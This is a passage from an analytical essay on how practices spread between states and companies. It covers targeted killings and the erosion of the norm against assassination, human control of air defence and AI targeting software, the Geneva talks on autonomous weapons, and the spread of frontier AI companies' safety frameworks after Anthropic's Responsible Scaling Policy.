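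On the same day, however, Britain's mission to the UN told the Security Council that the strike had also been lawful as collective self-defence of Iraq, which Islamic State was attacking from Syria. This argument was less controversial, but it contradicted Cameron's statement that the strike had nothing to do with the coalition. The justifications probably differed because Cameron had to show members of Parliament that he had not defied their votes on Syria, while the diplomats wanted the least contentious legal ground.

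The government then gave Parliament's human rights committee a wider definition of imminence, as the "last window of opportunity" to stop an attack. In a January 2017 speech setting out the government's position, the attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said an attack could be imminent even without specific evidence of where it would happen or what form it would take.

A year before the strike, the barrister Jemima Stratford had advised parliamentarians that Britain had not adopted the expanded American version of self-defence. Her advice suggests that Britain's position did change, although she was not speaking for the government. An earlier attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, had rejected strikes against remote threats in 2004, but he had also said that the meaning of imminence would develop to meet new dangers. British lawyers had therefore left open the possibility of a broader definition well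 before Obama's lawyers wrote theirs.

American and British lawyers influenced each other. Wright's wording came from 16 principles that Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, had published in 2012. Bethlehem drew on discussions among government lawyers from several states with experience of such operations. Egan used his criteria in 2016, and Wright endorsed them in January 2017, followed in April by Australia's attorney general, George Brandis. Each government could then cite the others as evidence of accepted opinion. Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, told a British parliamentary group that powerful states had met and written principles that looked good to them. The wider idea of imminence spread among these allies, but they wrote much of it together, so it is hard to identify one government as the model for the rest.

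British scrutiny of the facts was also limited. Parliament's intelligence committee agreed that Khan posed a very serious threat. But the government withheld key documents, and the committee could not establish how ministers had decided that the threat amounted to an armed attack.

### Strikes at home and a strike that China did not make

On the day that Cameron spoke, Pakistan's army announced that it had killed three suspected militants with its own Burraq drone. Schmidt and Trenta say that the strike largely followed the American example. Pakistan had little legal need to follow it, because the strike was on its own territory. It did not have to invoke self-defence against an attack from abroad or show that a host government was unable to act. The same is true of Nigeria's strikes on Boko Haram, Iraq's on Islamic State and Turkey's on Kurdish militants within its borders. Human rights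 law and the rules for internal conflicts still limit whom these governments may kill, but governments had legal grounds for using force against rebels at home long before the United States armed a Predator. Only Turkey's cross-border strikes in Iraq and Syria raise the legal questions that the American argument was meant to answer.

China had armed drones and a possible use for them abroad. In February 2013, an official disclosed that Chinese police had captured the drug trafficker Naw Kham instead of striking him with a drone. Schmidt and Trenta think the decision had little to do with law or ethics, and that Beijing mainly wanted a public trial to show the efficiency of its police and courts. Their account relies on press reports and outside commentary, so the motive remains uncertain.

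Capture was also attractive to China because neighbouring Laos was able and willing to help. Laos arrested Naw Kham in April 2012 and handed him over. The American precedent had made a strike easier to imagine, and perhaps easier to defend, but it gave China no reason to prefer one. Brazil made a similar choice when it used an Israeli drone to find a wanted drug lord and then arrested him.

### From al-Qaeda to drug boats

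The United States has since applied its argument to people much further from al-Qaeda than Khan was. In January 2020 it stretched the argument from armed groups to a state's own officers when it killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani with a drone in Baghdad. On 2 September 2025 American forces destroyed a boat in the Caribbean, and Trump announced that they had killed 11 drug traffickers. By the end of the year, the administration had announced 35 such strikes in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, which had killed at least 115 people.

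The administration had designated several Latin American cartels as terrorist organisations earlier in 2025. That autumn it told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels and that the people on the boats were "unlawful combatants". It also called the strikes self-defence, arguing that the drugs cartels smuggle kill Americans.

The legal case for striking the cartels relies mainly on the claim of a war without a fixed battlefield. The strikes took place at sea, so there was no host state to describe as unable or unwilling to deal with the threat. Congress had authorised force against al-Qaeda after the group declared war on the United States and attacked it, but it had not authorised a war against the cartels, which were selling drugs. Smuggling causes deaths through a long chain of sales and purchases, which is very different from an armed attack, even under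 the broadest definition of imminence that Obama's lawyers used.

The strikes would also have failed Obama's 2013 test, which allowed a strike only if capture was infeasible, because the US Coast Guard had been stopping such boats and arresting their crews for decades. In October 2025 the US Navy picked up two survivors of one strike. The government sent them home to Colombia and Ecuador without detaining them as enemy fighters or prosecuting them as smugglers.

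## How other states' silence or protest decides what becomes normal

A first mover can make a legal argument, but other governments decide whether to accept it. Most said little or nothing about two decades of American targeted killings.

Lawyers use the word acquiescence for silence that others read as acceptance. Such silence has a limited role in making customary law, but it also has a practical effect. A government considering killing an enemy abroad can look at what happened to the last government that did so. If nobody imposed sanctions or recalled an ambassador, another killing seems likely to have few diplomatic or economic consequences.

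### Does silence mean consent?

Avery Plaw and João Franco Reis read the muted reactions as tolerance. In a chapter of *Preventive Force* (Fisk and Ramos, 2016), they argue that the United States, Israel, Turkey and Russia were creating a new practice in customary law, and they review five cases that they think show growing acceptance of it. The practice they describe allows a state to respond only if it has suffered a lethal attack by an armed group abroad and a real, though not necessarily immediate, threat remains. The response must be confined to "limited, episodic exercises of force". Even this rule would not cover the Caribbean boat strikes.

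*After Action* (2023), a law review note, argues that American drone use and "careful legal gamesmanship" have brought the wider idea of imminence into customary law. It describes this as dangerous because more states and armed groups can now get drones.

*Targeted killing and the lack of acquiescence*, a 2019 article in the Leiden Journal of International Law, rejects this reading of silence. It notes that some governments did protest, and it argues that under the legal requirements for acquiescence, silence about American drone strikes does not amount to a legal position on targeted killing. It also stresses the inequality between the states involved, since a government that relies on American aid or protection may keep quiet for reasons unrelated to law. The article warns that lawyers who record this silence as consent risk complicity in the violence of dominant states.

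The 2019 article is more convincing on the law. While American officials refused to discuss the strikes, other governments had few official claims to answer, and Yemen and Pakistan, which had the clearest right to complain, had secretly consented. Silence after 2012 is harder to dismiss, because officials were by then defending the strikes in public. But Schmidt and Trenta found clear legal acceptance in only four states, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of *After Action*.

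Protest can mislead as well, since Pakistan objected to the strikes in public despite its consent.

Plaw and Reis's argument is stronger if it is about politics. Silence out of fear lowers the political risk of the next strike as much as silence out of agreement does, so the motive may not matter much for predicting what states will do.

A change from protest to silence is better evidence of acceptance than silence alone. *Bin Laden's targeted killing and emerging norms* (Jose, 2016) examines how reactions to targeted killings varied and treats bin Laden's death in 2011 as a watershed. Governments had generally condemned such killings before then. But bin Laden was an unusual target, and a government could welcome his death without accepting that states may kill less notorious people in the same way.

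### Three accounts of the rule against assassination

The dispute over whether acquiescence has given states a new permission is related to another, over whether the old prohibition on assassinating foreign leaders and officials has survived.

In *Is the International Norm Against Assassination Dead?* (2026), Sophie Duroy and Luca Trenta summarise the work of the political scientist Ward Thomas, who traced the norm against killing foreign leaders back to the seventeenth century. Two decades ago he warned that the American war on terror was eroding the norm and might end up justifying the killing of state officials. In 2005 he took some comfort from the "considerable stigma" that the word "assassination" still carried.

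Großklaus (2017) thinks the idea of erosion is too simple because it focuses on one narrowly defined norm and overemphasizes sudden shocks such as the attacks of 11 September. In his account, the rule against assassination was always tied to both state sovereignty and liberal thought. These deeper norms conflict, and a government can appeal to one of them to reinterpret the rule. It might argue, for instance, that a ruler who murders his own people has no claim to sovereign protection. Großklaus agrees that targeted killing is becoming normal, but he expects this to happen through gradual reinterpretation.

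Keating (2022), in *Membership has its Privileges*, was more optimistic. He accepted that most states had hardly criticised the United States and that drones were spreading, and he asked why a norm cascade had not followed. He drew on the English School, a tradition in international relations that distinguishes the international system (all the actors that affect one another) from international society (the states that recognise common rules). Keating argued that international society acts as a "firewall". In his view, states tolerated the killing of violent non-state actors because they were outside that society, and the practice had so far been confined to them.

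If Thomas was right, tolerated killings of militants should lead to killings of officials. If Keating was right, they should not.

### A general at Baghdad airport

On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani near Baghdad's airport. He commanded the Quds Force, the foreign operations branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, so he was an officer in the armed forces of a UN member state.

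American officials called the strike on Soleimani a "defensive action" and said he was planning attacks on Americans. Just Security, an online law journal, pointed out that officials had used the same language about terrorists for years. Duroy and Trenta add that the administration soon moved from claiming self-defence to arguing that Soleimani had "American blood on his hands".

Iran wrote to the UN the same day, calling the strike "State terrorism" and a gross violation of international law, according to Just Security's *Iran's Unlawful Reprisal (and Ours)*. Iraqi officials condemned it as a breach of sovereignty, and the Georgetown Security Studies Review notes that Iraq's parliament voted to expel American forces. China, Russia and Syria also called the strike illegal. In a joint statement that did not mention the killing, the leaders of Britain, France and Germany asked all parties for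 "utmost restraint and responsibility", as USIP's *Part 7: International Reactions* records.

Reactions seem to have softened since April 1986, when the United States bombed Libya, possibly in an attempt to kill Muammar Gaddafi. Washington presented the raid as an attack on a military facility, but the UN General Assembly still condemned it as a violation of the UN Charter. The Assembly passed no such resolution about the killing of Soleimani, although the United States openly said it had meant to kill him.

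The killing of Soleimani was already a problem for Keating's account, which appeared more than two years later. The best defence of the account is that the United States had designated the Revolutionary Guard a terrorist organisation in 2019 and treated Soleimani as a terrorist leader who happened to hold a military rank. On that reading, Washington still felt it had to place him outside international society before killing him. But a limit on who may be killed offers little protection if the attacker can decide whom it covers.

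### Iran's head of state

On 28 February 2026 Israeli jets, with American intelligence and support, bombed a compound in Tehran and killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989, along with members of his family. The jets were crewed, so the strike tested the norm, not drones. According to Duroy and Trenta, neither Israel nor the United States had directly killed a sitting head of state before.

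In an analysis published two days later, Duroy and Trenta argue that the norm had survived earlier violations because governments either hid what they had done or claimed a legal exemption, which implied that assassination needed an excuse. During the Cold War the United States plotted in secret against Fidel Castro. When it later bombed places where Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein might be, it said their deaths would have been incidental. In 2026 the two governments openly celebrated Khamenei's death, and their public statements dwelt on his record and the quality of their intelligence. Donald Trump called him one of the most evil people in history.

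Duroy and Trenta worry most about this move from legal reasons to moral ones. Other states can dispute a legal claim on the facts or the law, but they have much less to argue about if the only test is whether the target was bad enough. Duroy and Trenta see the same move in 2022, when Joe Biden announced the killing of the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri with the words "justice has been delivered" and offered no legal case.

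The strike opened a war, which complicates their account, because in a war a state may target an enemy's military commanders, and Khamenei was commander-in-chief of Iran's armed forces. One could therefore argue that the main wrong was starting the war, and that killing him was part of fighting it. On that view, a government that wanted to follow the precedent would have to be ready for a war, and few are. Other governments' reactions are also harder to read as a judgment on the killing, since many were responding to the whole attack.

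The table sorts selected governments by what they said after each killing.

| Response | Soleimani, January 2020 | Khamenei, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Condemned it or called it unlawful | Iran ("State terrorism"); Iraq (breach of sovereignty); China, Russia and Syria (illegal) | Iran ("great crime"); China (breach of sovereignty and the UN Charter); Russia (breach of morality and law); Pakistan and Bangladesh (breach of international law); Belarus; Malaysia |
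| Regretted it without condemning it | Mali (reservations) | Turkey (sadness); Iraq (three days of mourning); Armenia, Azerbaijan and Chad (condolences) |
| Silent on the killing itself | Britain, France and Germany (call for restraint); Canada (call for de-escalation) | India (no condemnation); North Korea (condemned the attack on Iran without mentioning Khamenei) |
| Approved of the operation or welcomed the death | Israel (self-defence); several NATO members (support for the United States) | Argentina and Canada (support for the operation); Ukraine (celebration); Britain, Australia and Latvia (few or none would mourn him); European Commission ("renewed hope") |

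Duroy and Trenta say that a norm erodes when violations become routine, standards of justification fall and adverse reactions diminish. The table only partly supports the point about reactions, because China and Russia condemned both killings, the second more strongly. China's foreign ministry called Khamenei's death "a serious violation of Iran's sovereignty and security" (Al-Monitor, 2026). In a published message, Vladimir Putin called it a murder "in cynical violation of all norms of human morality and international law" (Reuters, 2026).

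Western governments, though, moved from reticence towards approval. Britain had asked for restraint after the death of a general, but said that few people would mourn a head of state. Canada went from urging de-escalation to supporting the strikes. Reuters' *Global reaction to the killing of Iran's Khamenei* (2026) quotes Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, as speaking of "renewed hope for the people of Iran" while also warning of instability. None of these remarks asserts a right to kill foreign leaders, so they are poor evidence of acceptance as law, but they are rather good evidence of how little opposition such a killing now meets among America's allies.

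The split fits Großklaus's account better than the view that the rule against assassination has steadily declined. Those who objected mostly appealed to sovereignty, and those who welcomed the death mostly appealed to what Khamenei had done to Iranians and others. Both ideas were part of the rule from the start.

Objections from Iran's partners prove less than they seem to, because Russia and China had strategic reasons to side with Tehran. Pakistan's statement is more useful. Its prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, said that it was "an age-old convention" that heads of state and government should not be targeted, a remark quoted in The Algemeiner's *Global Leaders React to the Killing of Iran's Khamenei* (2026). That is a general rule, which would protect leaders whom Pakistan dislikes as well. (Sharif also had angry crowds at home to think about.)

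*Not completely the new normal* distinguishes disputes about when a norm applies, which can strengthen the norm, from disputes about whether it should exist, which can weaken it. The governments that welcomed Khamenei's death treated him as a special case rather than proposing that states may kill each other's leaders whenever they like. The norm therefore survives, but with an undefined exception that any government could claim for its own enemies.

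### What is left of the firewall

Keating made a claim about conduct and a claim about acceptance, and the killing of Khamenei affects them differently.

It refutes the claim about conduct. States no longer confine targeted killing to violent non-state actors, and belonging to the society of states did not protect even a head of state. Iran had a seat at the UN and embassies around the world, and officials from at least 30 countries attended Khamenei's funeral in July. Keating's defenders could still answer that Iran was a pariah and so was never fully a member. But if a state loses its membership whenever a stronger one attacks it, the theory cannot predict any killing, because it can be made to fit every killing after the fact.

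Keating argued that international society would stop these operations from becoming generally acceptable between states. That claim remains open, because one killing by two allied governments does not show that they have become so. Several governments called the killing unlawful, and most took no clear side in the war. Refuting this part of Keating's argument would require other states to defend the killing of officials as a normal right, or to begin killing them openly with little complaint from the rest.

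It is still uncertain whether any other state has since cited or imitated the killing. None of the governments in the table claimed the same right for itself, but they spoke mostly in the first days, long before any government could have planned and carried out a similar attack. Good evidence of imitation would be a government openly killing another country's leader and either citing Khamenei's case or offering the victim's wickedness as its whole defence. A secret plot against a foreign leader should not count, because states hatched such plots long before 2026.

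A government considering this would also have to guess how other governments would react, and the American experience may be a poor guide. In 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, and more than 20 other countries expelled Russian diplomats. The use of a banned chemical weapon explains part of that response, but many of the same governments had said very little about American killings in Yemen and Pakistan. The warnings of 2011 were that China or Russia could borrow the American argument and expect the same treatment. Other governments have not been that consistent, and a state with fewer allies than the United States would be unwise to count on their silence.

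## How operating routines set the standard for human control of military AI

Other governments usually learn of a killing after it has happened. By then, the armed force responsible has decided what its software may do alone and trained its people to work that way. Bode and Huelss (2018) argue in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* that even such decisions, which hardly anyone debates in public, create norms.

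Bode and Huelss think the standard account of norms, in which promoters persuade states by open argument, leaves out everything that engineers, trainers and crews do. They distinguish fundamental norms, about what is morally right, from procedural norms, about what works well inside an organisation. The two can conflict. Almost every government accepts the fundamental norm that people should control the use of force. But if a military values speed, its routines may leave an operator a few seconds to object to a computer's choice, and it may come to count those seconds as human control.

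In their later book, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, Bode and Huelss (2022) say drones changed standards in a similar way, because access to the aircraft seems to have made targeted killing acceptable to some states.

### A minute to decide

The main example is air defence, where armed forces have used automated weapons for decades. In a missile battery such as the American Patriot, radar follows an object and software compares its speed, height and course with stored profiles of aircraft and missiles. The operator sees the result as a symbol on a screen. In automatic mode the system fires unless the operator stops it, while in other modes the operator has to approve the shot.

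There is little time for either. A missile flying at 700 metres per second arrives 57 seconds after radar first detects it 40 kilometres away.

On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile, and the jet did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself. A British board of inquiry found that the operators had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The operators approved the shot, so a human was formally in control. But they could not see the aircraft, and nearly everything they knew about it came from the system whose classification they were supposed to check.

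The roboticist Noel Sharkey divides human control of weapons into five levels. At the highest level, a person deliberates about a specific target before starting an attack. At lower levels, a person picks a target from a program's list, or has a limited time to veto the program's choice. The Patriot crew were officially above the veto level, but in practice they were close to it.

More human involvement does not always save lives. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Its computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship.

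A harder problem for Bode and Huelss's argument is that an army can repeat a routine for years without anyone thinking it right. A routine becomes a norm only when people use it to judge new conduct. The American rules on autonomous weapons are good evidence that this has happened in air defence. They treat supervised defensive systems as accepted and require extra approval mainly for weapons that go further.

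### The American directive

Those rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued on 21 November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2012 text, as FAS quotes it, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...". The revision dropped the word "human", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). This probably changes little, since the operator is still a person.

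The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out two further categories. With a supervised autonomous weapon, an operator can watch and stop an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. Bode and Huelss object that the directive barely explains what "selected" means, although the difference between a semi-autonomous and an autonomous weapon depends on it.

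The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires three senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and a partly different group of three to approve it before it is fielded. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at objects and not at people. The 2023 revision extended the exemption to the defence of unmanned vehicles and vessels.

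The directive bans no type of weapon, but Human Rights Watch called the 2012 version the world's first moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, partly because it was due to expire after ten years. The physicist Mark Gubrud rightly objected that such expiry dates are routine and that the text allows waivers. Michael Horowitz, the drone scholar who was running the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office when the revision came out, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular system, according to Breaking Defense.

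Every weapon must allow commanders and operators to use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper explained that "appropriate" was a deliberately flexible term, and that the appropriate level could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. Human judgment does not require manual control. A commander who decides when, where and why to release an autonomous weapon may have exercised enough judgment.

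Similar wording now appears in several other texts. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, sets the American, British and NATO versions side by side. The table also includes the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles and the 2023 political declaration.

| Text | Wording on the human role |
|---|---|
| US directive, 2012 and 2023 | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
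| Pentagon AI principles, 2020 | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" |
| NATO AI principles, 2021, revised 2024 | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" |
| Political declaration, 2023 | "appropriate care" |
| British defence policy, 2022 and 2024 | "context-appropriate human involvement"; "appropriate human oversight" |

NATO's phrase is identical to the Pentagon's, which is strong evidence of copying, though the United States, as a member, also had to approve NATO's text. The evidence for Britain is mixed, because it uses the American adjective but also promises "meaningful human control", a phrase popularized by the disarmament group Article 36. Britain once defined an autonomous system as one able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". Hardly any weapon that armies might soon buy could meet that definition, and Bode and Huelss suspect that it let Britain avoid the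 problem.

The US State Department published its non-binding *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in November 2023. A year later, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. Besides appropriate care, the declaration calls for senior officials to oversee the most consequential systems. This is a loose version of the American review, as it does not specify who must approve a weapon or when. The final text omits an earlier draft's call for states to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions.

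The directive's definition of autonomous weapons has spread more widely than its procedure for approving them. Christof Heyns, the UN investigator who had warned about drone precedents, defined the weapons in almost the same words, and so do many people who want to ban them. The directive's flexible requirement for "appropriate" human judgment has spread among American allies. Its more demanding requirement, that named officials approve a weapon at two fixed stages, is much harder to find elsewhere. Other governments have had little chance to see how that review works, since the Pentagon would not tell DefenseScoop in 2023 whether any weapon had gone through it.

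The directive is under revision again. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The update was due by 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. In Congress, a Senate committee has approved a draft that would write the review process and the phrase about human judgment into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the draft would finally specify what the phrase requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it chose its targets. The draft, whose prospects were uncertain, also urges the Pentagon to take full advantage of autonomous weapons.

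### Software that proposes targets

Most of the AI that armed forces are known to use in targeting falls outside the directive's definition, because it recommends targets and people carry out the attacks with ordinary weapons.

Israel has acknowledged using a system called the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites to strike in Gaza. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of its armed forces, said in a 2023 interview that the military had once produced about 50 targets in Gaza a year, and that a new system had produced 100 in a day.

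Claims about the use of AI to target people are less certain. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that another system, Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The sources said officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that it belonged to a man, although they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

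If the officers' account is right, one person could have approved the whole list in about 205 hours, or five working weeks. At half an hour per name, it would have taken more than nine years. A Patriot crew has a minute to decide because a missile may be on its way. No such threat forced anyone in Gaza to decide in 20 seconds, so the military would have chosen that pace to get through the large number of names that software had produced.

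The best-established use of AI in Ukraine is guiding drones through the last part of their flight. A pilot marks a vehicle on the video feed, and the software steers the drone into it even if jamming cuts the radio link. Under the American definition this is semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target. Claims that drones also choose targets come mostly from manufacturers, who want to sell them, or from the opposing side. Ukraine's military intelligence agency said in 2025 that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets by itself. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists as saying that such drones have struck independently in a few cases but are not yet in wide use. Software that relies on human approval is more common. Alex Karp, who also had a product to sell as chief executive of the American data company Palantir,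 said in 2023 that his firm was responsible for most of Ukraine's targeting.

The United States uses Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one screen and helps officers find and rank targets. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American AI policy group ARI, cites press reports that American forces used Anthropic's model Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (Operation Absolute Resolve), and later, through Maven, in the war with Iran. The Wall Street Journal based its account of the Venezuelan operation on unnamed sources. These reports make it likely that American forces used Claude, but they are weak evidence of how much its output determined what those forces attacked.

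The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* states that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. Anthropic had refused to allow that use, and its refusal became part of a dispute over its contract. The refusal did not cover software that helps people choose targets.

American doctrine may be changing too. According to the Russian state agency Sputnik, citing a Western news report on an internal document, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in 2026. Under present rules humans initiate actions, but the new text reportedly describes future systems in which AI would initiate them under human control. Sputnik is a poor source on the Pentagon, but if the report is accurate, operators would shift from making choices themselves to catching a system's bad ones, as air defence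 crews have long had to do.

The CSIS paper argues that the directive should treat the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system. In June 2026 a House committee took a similar view and voted to extend the directive to mission planning. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called this a "big change". Until a measure like this passes, the best-known written standard for human control will not apply to the software where the routine is changing fastest.

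### Who copies these practices

It is hard to find a government that openly cites Israel's or America's use of targeting software to justify its own. A government that says a human approved every target has little need to cite a precedent, because by its own account it has done nothing new.

Militaries that buy an early user's system can also adopt its routines. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, about six months after it set out what it needed. A buyer of such a system acquires its screens, rankings and default settings, and officers then train with them. Turkey's customers learned drone warfare from the seller in a similar way, but NATO can still set its own rules on who approves a strike. Weapons sales can spread routines too. India and Azerbaijan have also acquired Israel's Harop, a loitering munition that its maker says can find and attack targets autonomously. Some such weapons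 can switch between human and autonomous control, so the buyer decides how much autonomy to use.

Competition is the other likely route. American officials have said they might be compelled to build fully autonomous weapons if rivals did, which gives any rival that believes them a reason to start early.

Some governments have written stricter rules. In 2018 Belgium's parliament asked the government to make sure that its armed forces never used killer robots, though Belgium had few such weapons to give up. More impressively, the United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle for the United States and China. The Senate committee's draft would make it American law. Rivals could agree on this partly because each of them would be in danger if another's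 software started a nuclear war by mistake, whereas software that produces target lists faster mainly endangers the other side.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. Decisions need consensus, so any country can block them. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) went to a review conference in November 2026 with a proposal to start negotiating binding rules. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted negotiations under way that year.

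The conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to that. It told a group of government experts to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, but it put off deciding whether the instrument would be binding. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already covered these weapons. The Swiss chair called the compromise a significant step forward, but the Red Cross regretted it, and Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

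The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them. That is about half of UN members, well above the one-third at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to spread quickly. But the states holding out include leading developers of the weapons, and a treaty would have little effect if they refused to join.

Meanwhile the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, and that the armed services were to receive instructions on career fields for robotics by 4 December 2026. If both timetables hold, American forces will be training specialists in autonomous warfare, and teaching them some standard of human control, at least a year before the diplomats in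 Geneva finish their recommendations.

Bode and Huelss compare weapons that states regulated before use with weapons they regulated afterwards. Their example of successful regulation before use is the ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed in 1995, before any army had made the weapons fully operational. In 2016, China held up that ban as a model for autonomous weapons. But a laser built to blind people is easy to describe, and armies could give it up while keeping lasers that measure distance or guide bombs. Autonomy, by contrast, is a feature that engineers can add to almost any weapon, sometimes through a software update, and armies expect a great deal from it.

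The book places chemical weapons, submarines and nuclear weapons in the other group because comprehensive rules followed their use in war. But many states, including Germany, had already promised in 1899 not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, which the wording arguably didn't cover. A rule made in advance can fail because its drafters guessed wrong about how armies would use the weapon. Negotiators in Geneva risk the same failure if their ban covers robots that find and attack targets on their own but not officers who approve a computer's list of targets.

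Submarine warfare is a clear case of practice overriding a rule. A 1936 agreement required submarines to put a merchant ship's crew in a place of safety before sinking the ship, but both sides ignored the requirement in the Second World War. The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rules, but did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because the American navy had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war.

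States that want binding rules can get around the consensus requirement by negotiating a separate treaty. When the same convention failed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1996, Canada and other states negotiated their own ban, the treaty of 1997. Russia, China and the United States never joined it. Armies had been laying mines for generations, but the ban still changed what many of them did. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set a standard for the states that have not yet bought them, still most of the world, but it would have to start without the countries now writing the routines.

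## How safety frameworks spread between AI companies and into law

AI companies have also written rules for themselves, and these have spread faster than any rules diplomats in Geneva have produced. On 19 September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a frontier AI developer. The policy covered only catastrophic risks, such as those that could cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into safety levels, each with its own precautions. If a model became too capable for the precautions in place, Anthropic would pause training or delay release until it had better ones.

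METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had introduced the idea earlier in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Companies that seem to have copied Anthropic may therefore have been following METR.

### From one company to twelve

Before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government urged developers to adopt "responsible capability scaling", a term close to Anthropic's own name for the practice. Anthropic replied in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it hoped all frontier developers would adopt such policies. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024.

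Four days later, 16 companies made a pledge at a summit in Seoul, and four more had joined by February 2025. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set out what level of risk the company considered intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. An earlier edition of the comparison, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies when they signed.

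The South Korean company Naver published its framework in June 2024, and the American start-up Magic published one in July. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI published theirs in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) is consistent with this, counting at least 12 companies with frameworks, over half of them announced that year. Only two companies had followed Anthropic in the eight months between its policy and the Seoul summit. The governments' request and deadline probably led most of the rest to publish, although the request was close to what the three early companies already had.

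Eight of the 20 signatories did not publish a framework of this kind. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no published framework: the Chinese companies 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), Mistral in France, Inflection AI in the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) noted that two other large Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had neither signed nor published a framework.

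By July 2026 Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral still had no framework, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. The index warns against reading too much into this for China, where companies often follow draft laws and official standards before they take effect and so have less use for public promises. Three Chinese companies signed the Seoul pledge, but it produced no Chinese frameworks. The pledge still did a little better than the 2016 declaration on drone exports, which China never signed.

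### What the later companies kept

METR's 2025 report compares the 12 frameworks. The table shows what became of the main features of the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy.

| Feature | Anthropic's version | Frameworks that have it | How others changed it | Left out by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that trigger stronger safeguards | 9 of 12 | OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" levels; xAI uses scores on set tests | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
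| Tests of a model's full ability | Tests without safety training and with extra fine-tuning | 7 of 12 | Meta adapts its tests to how it plans to release the model | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
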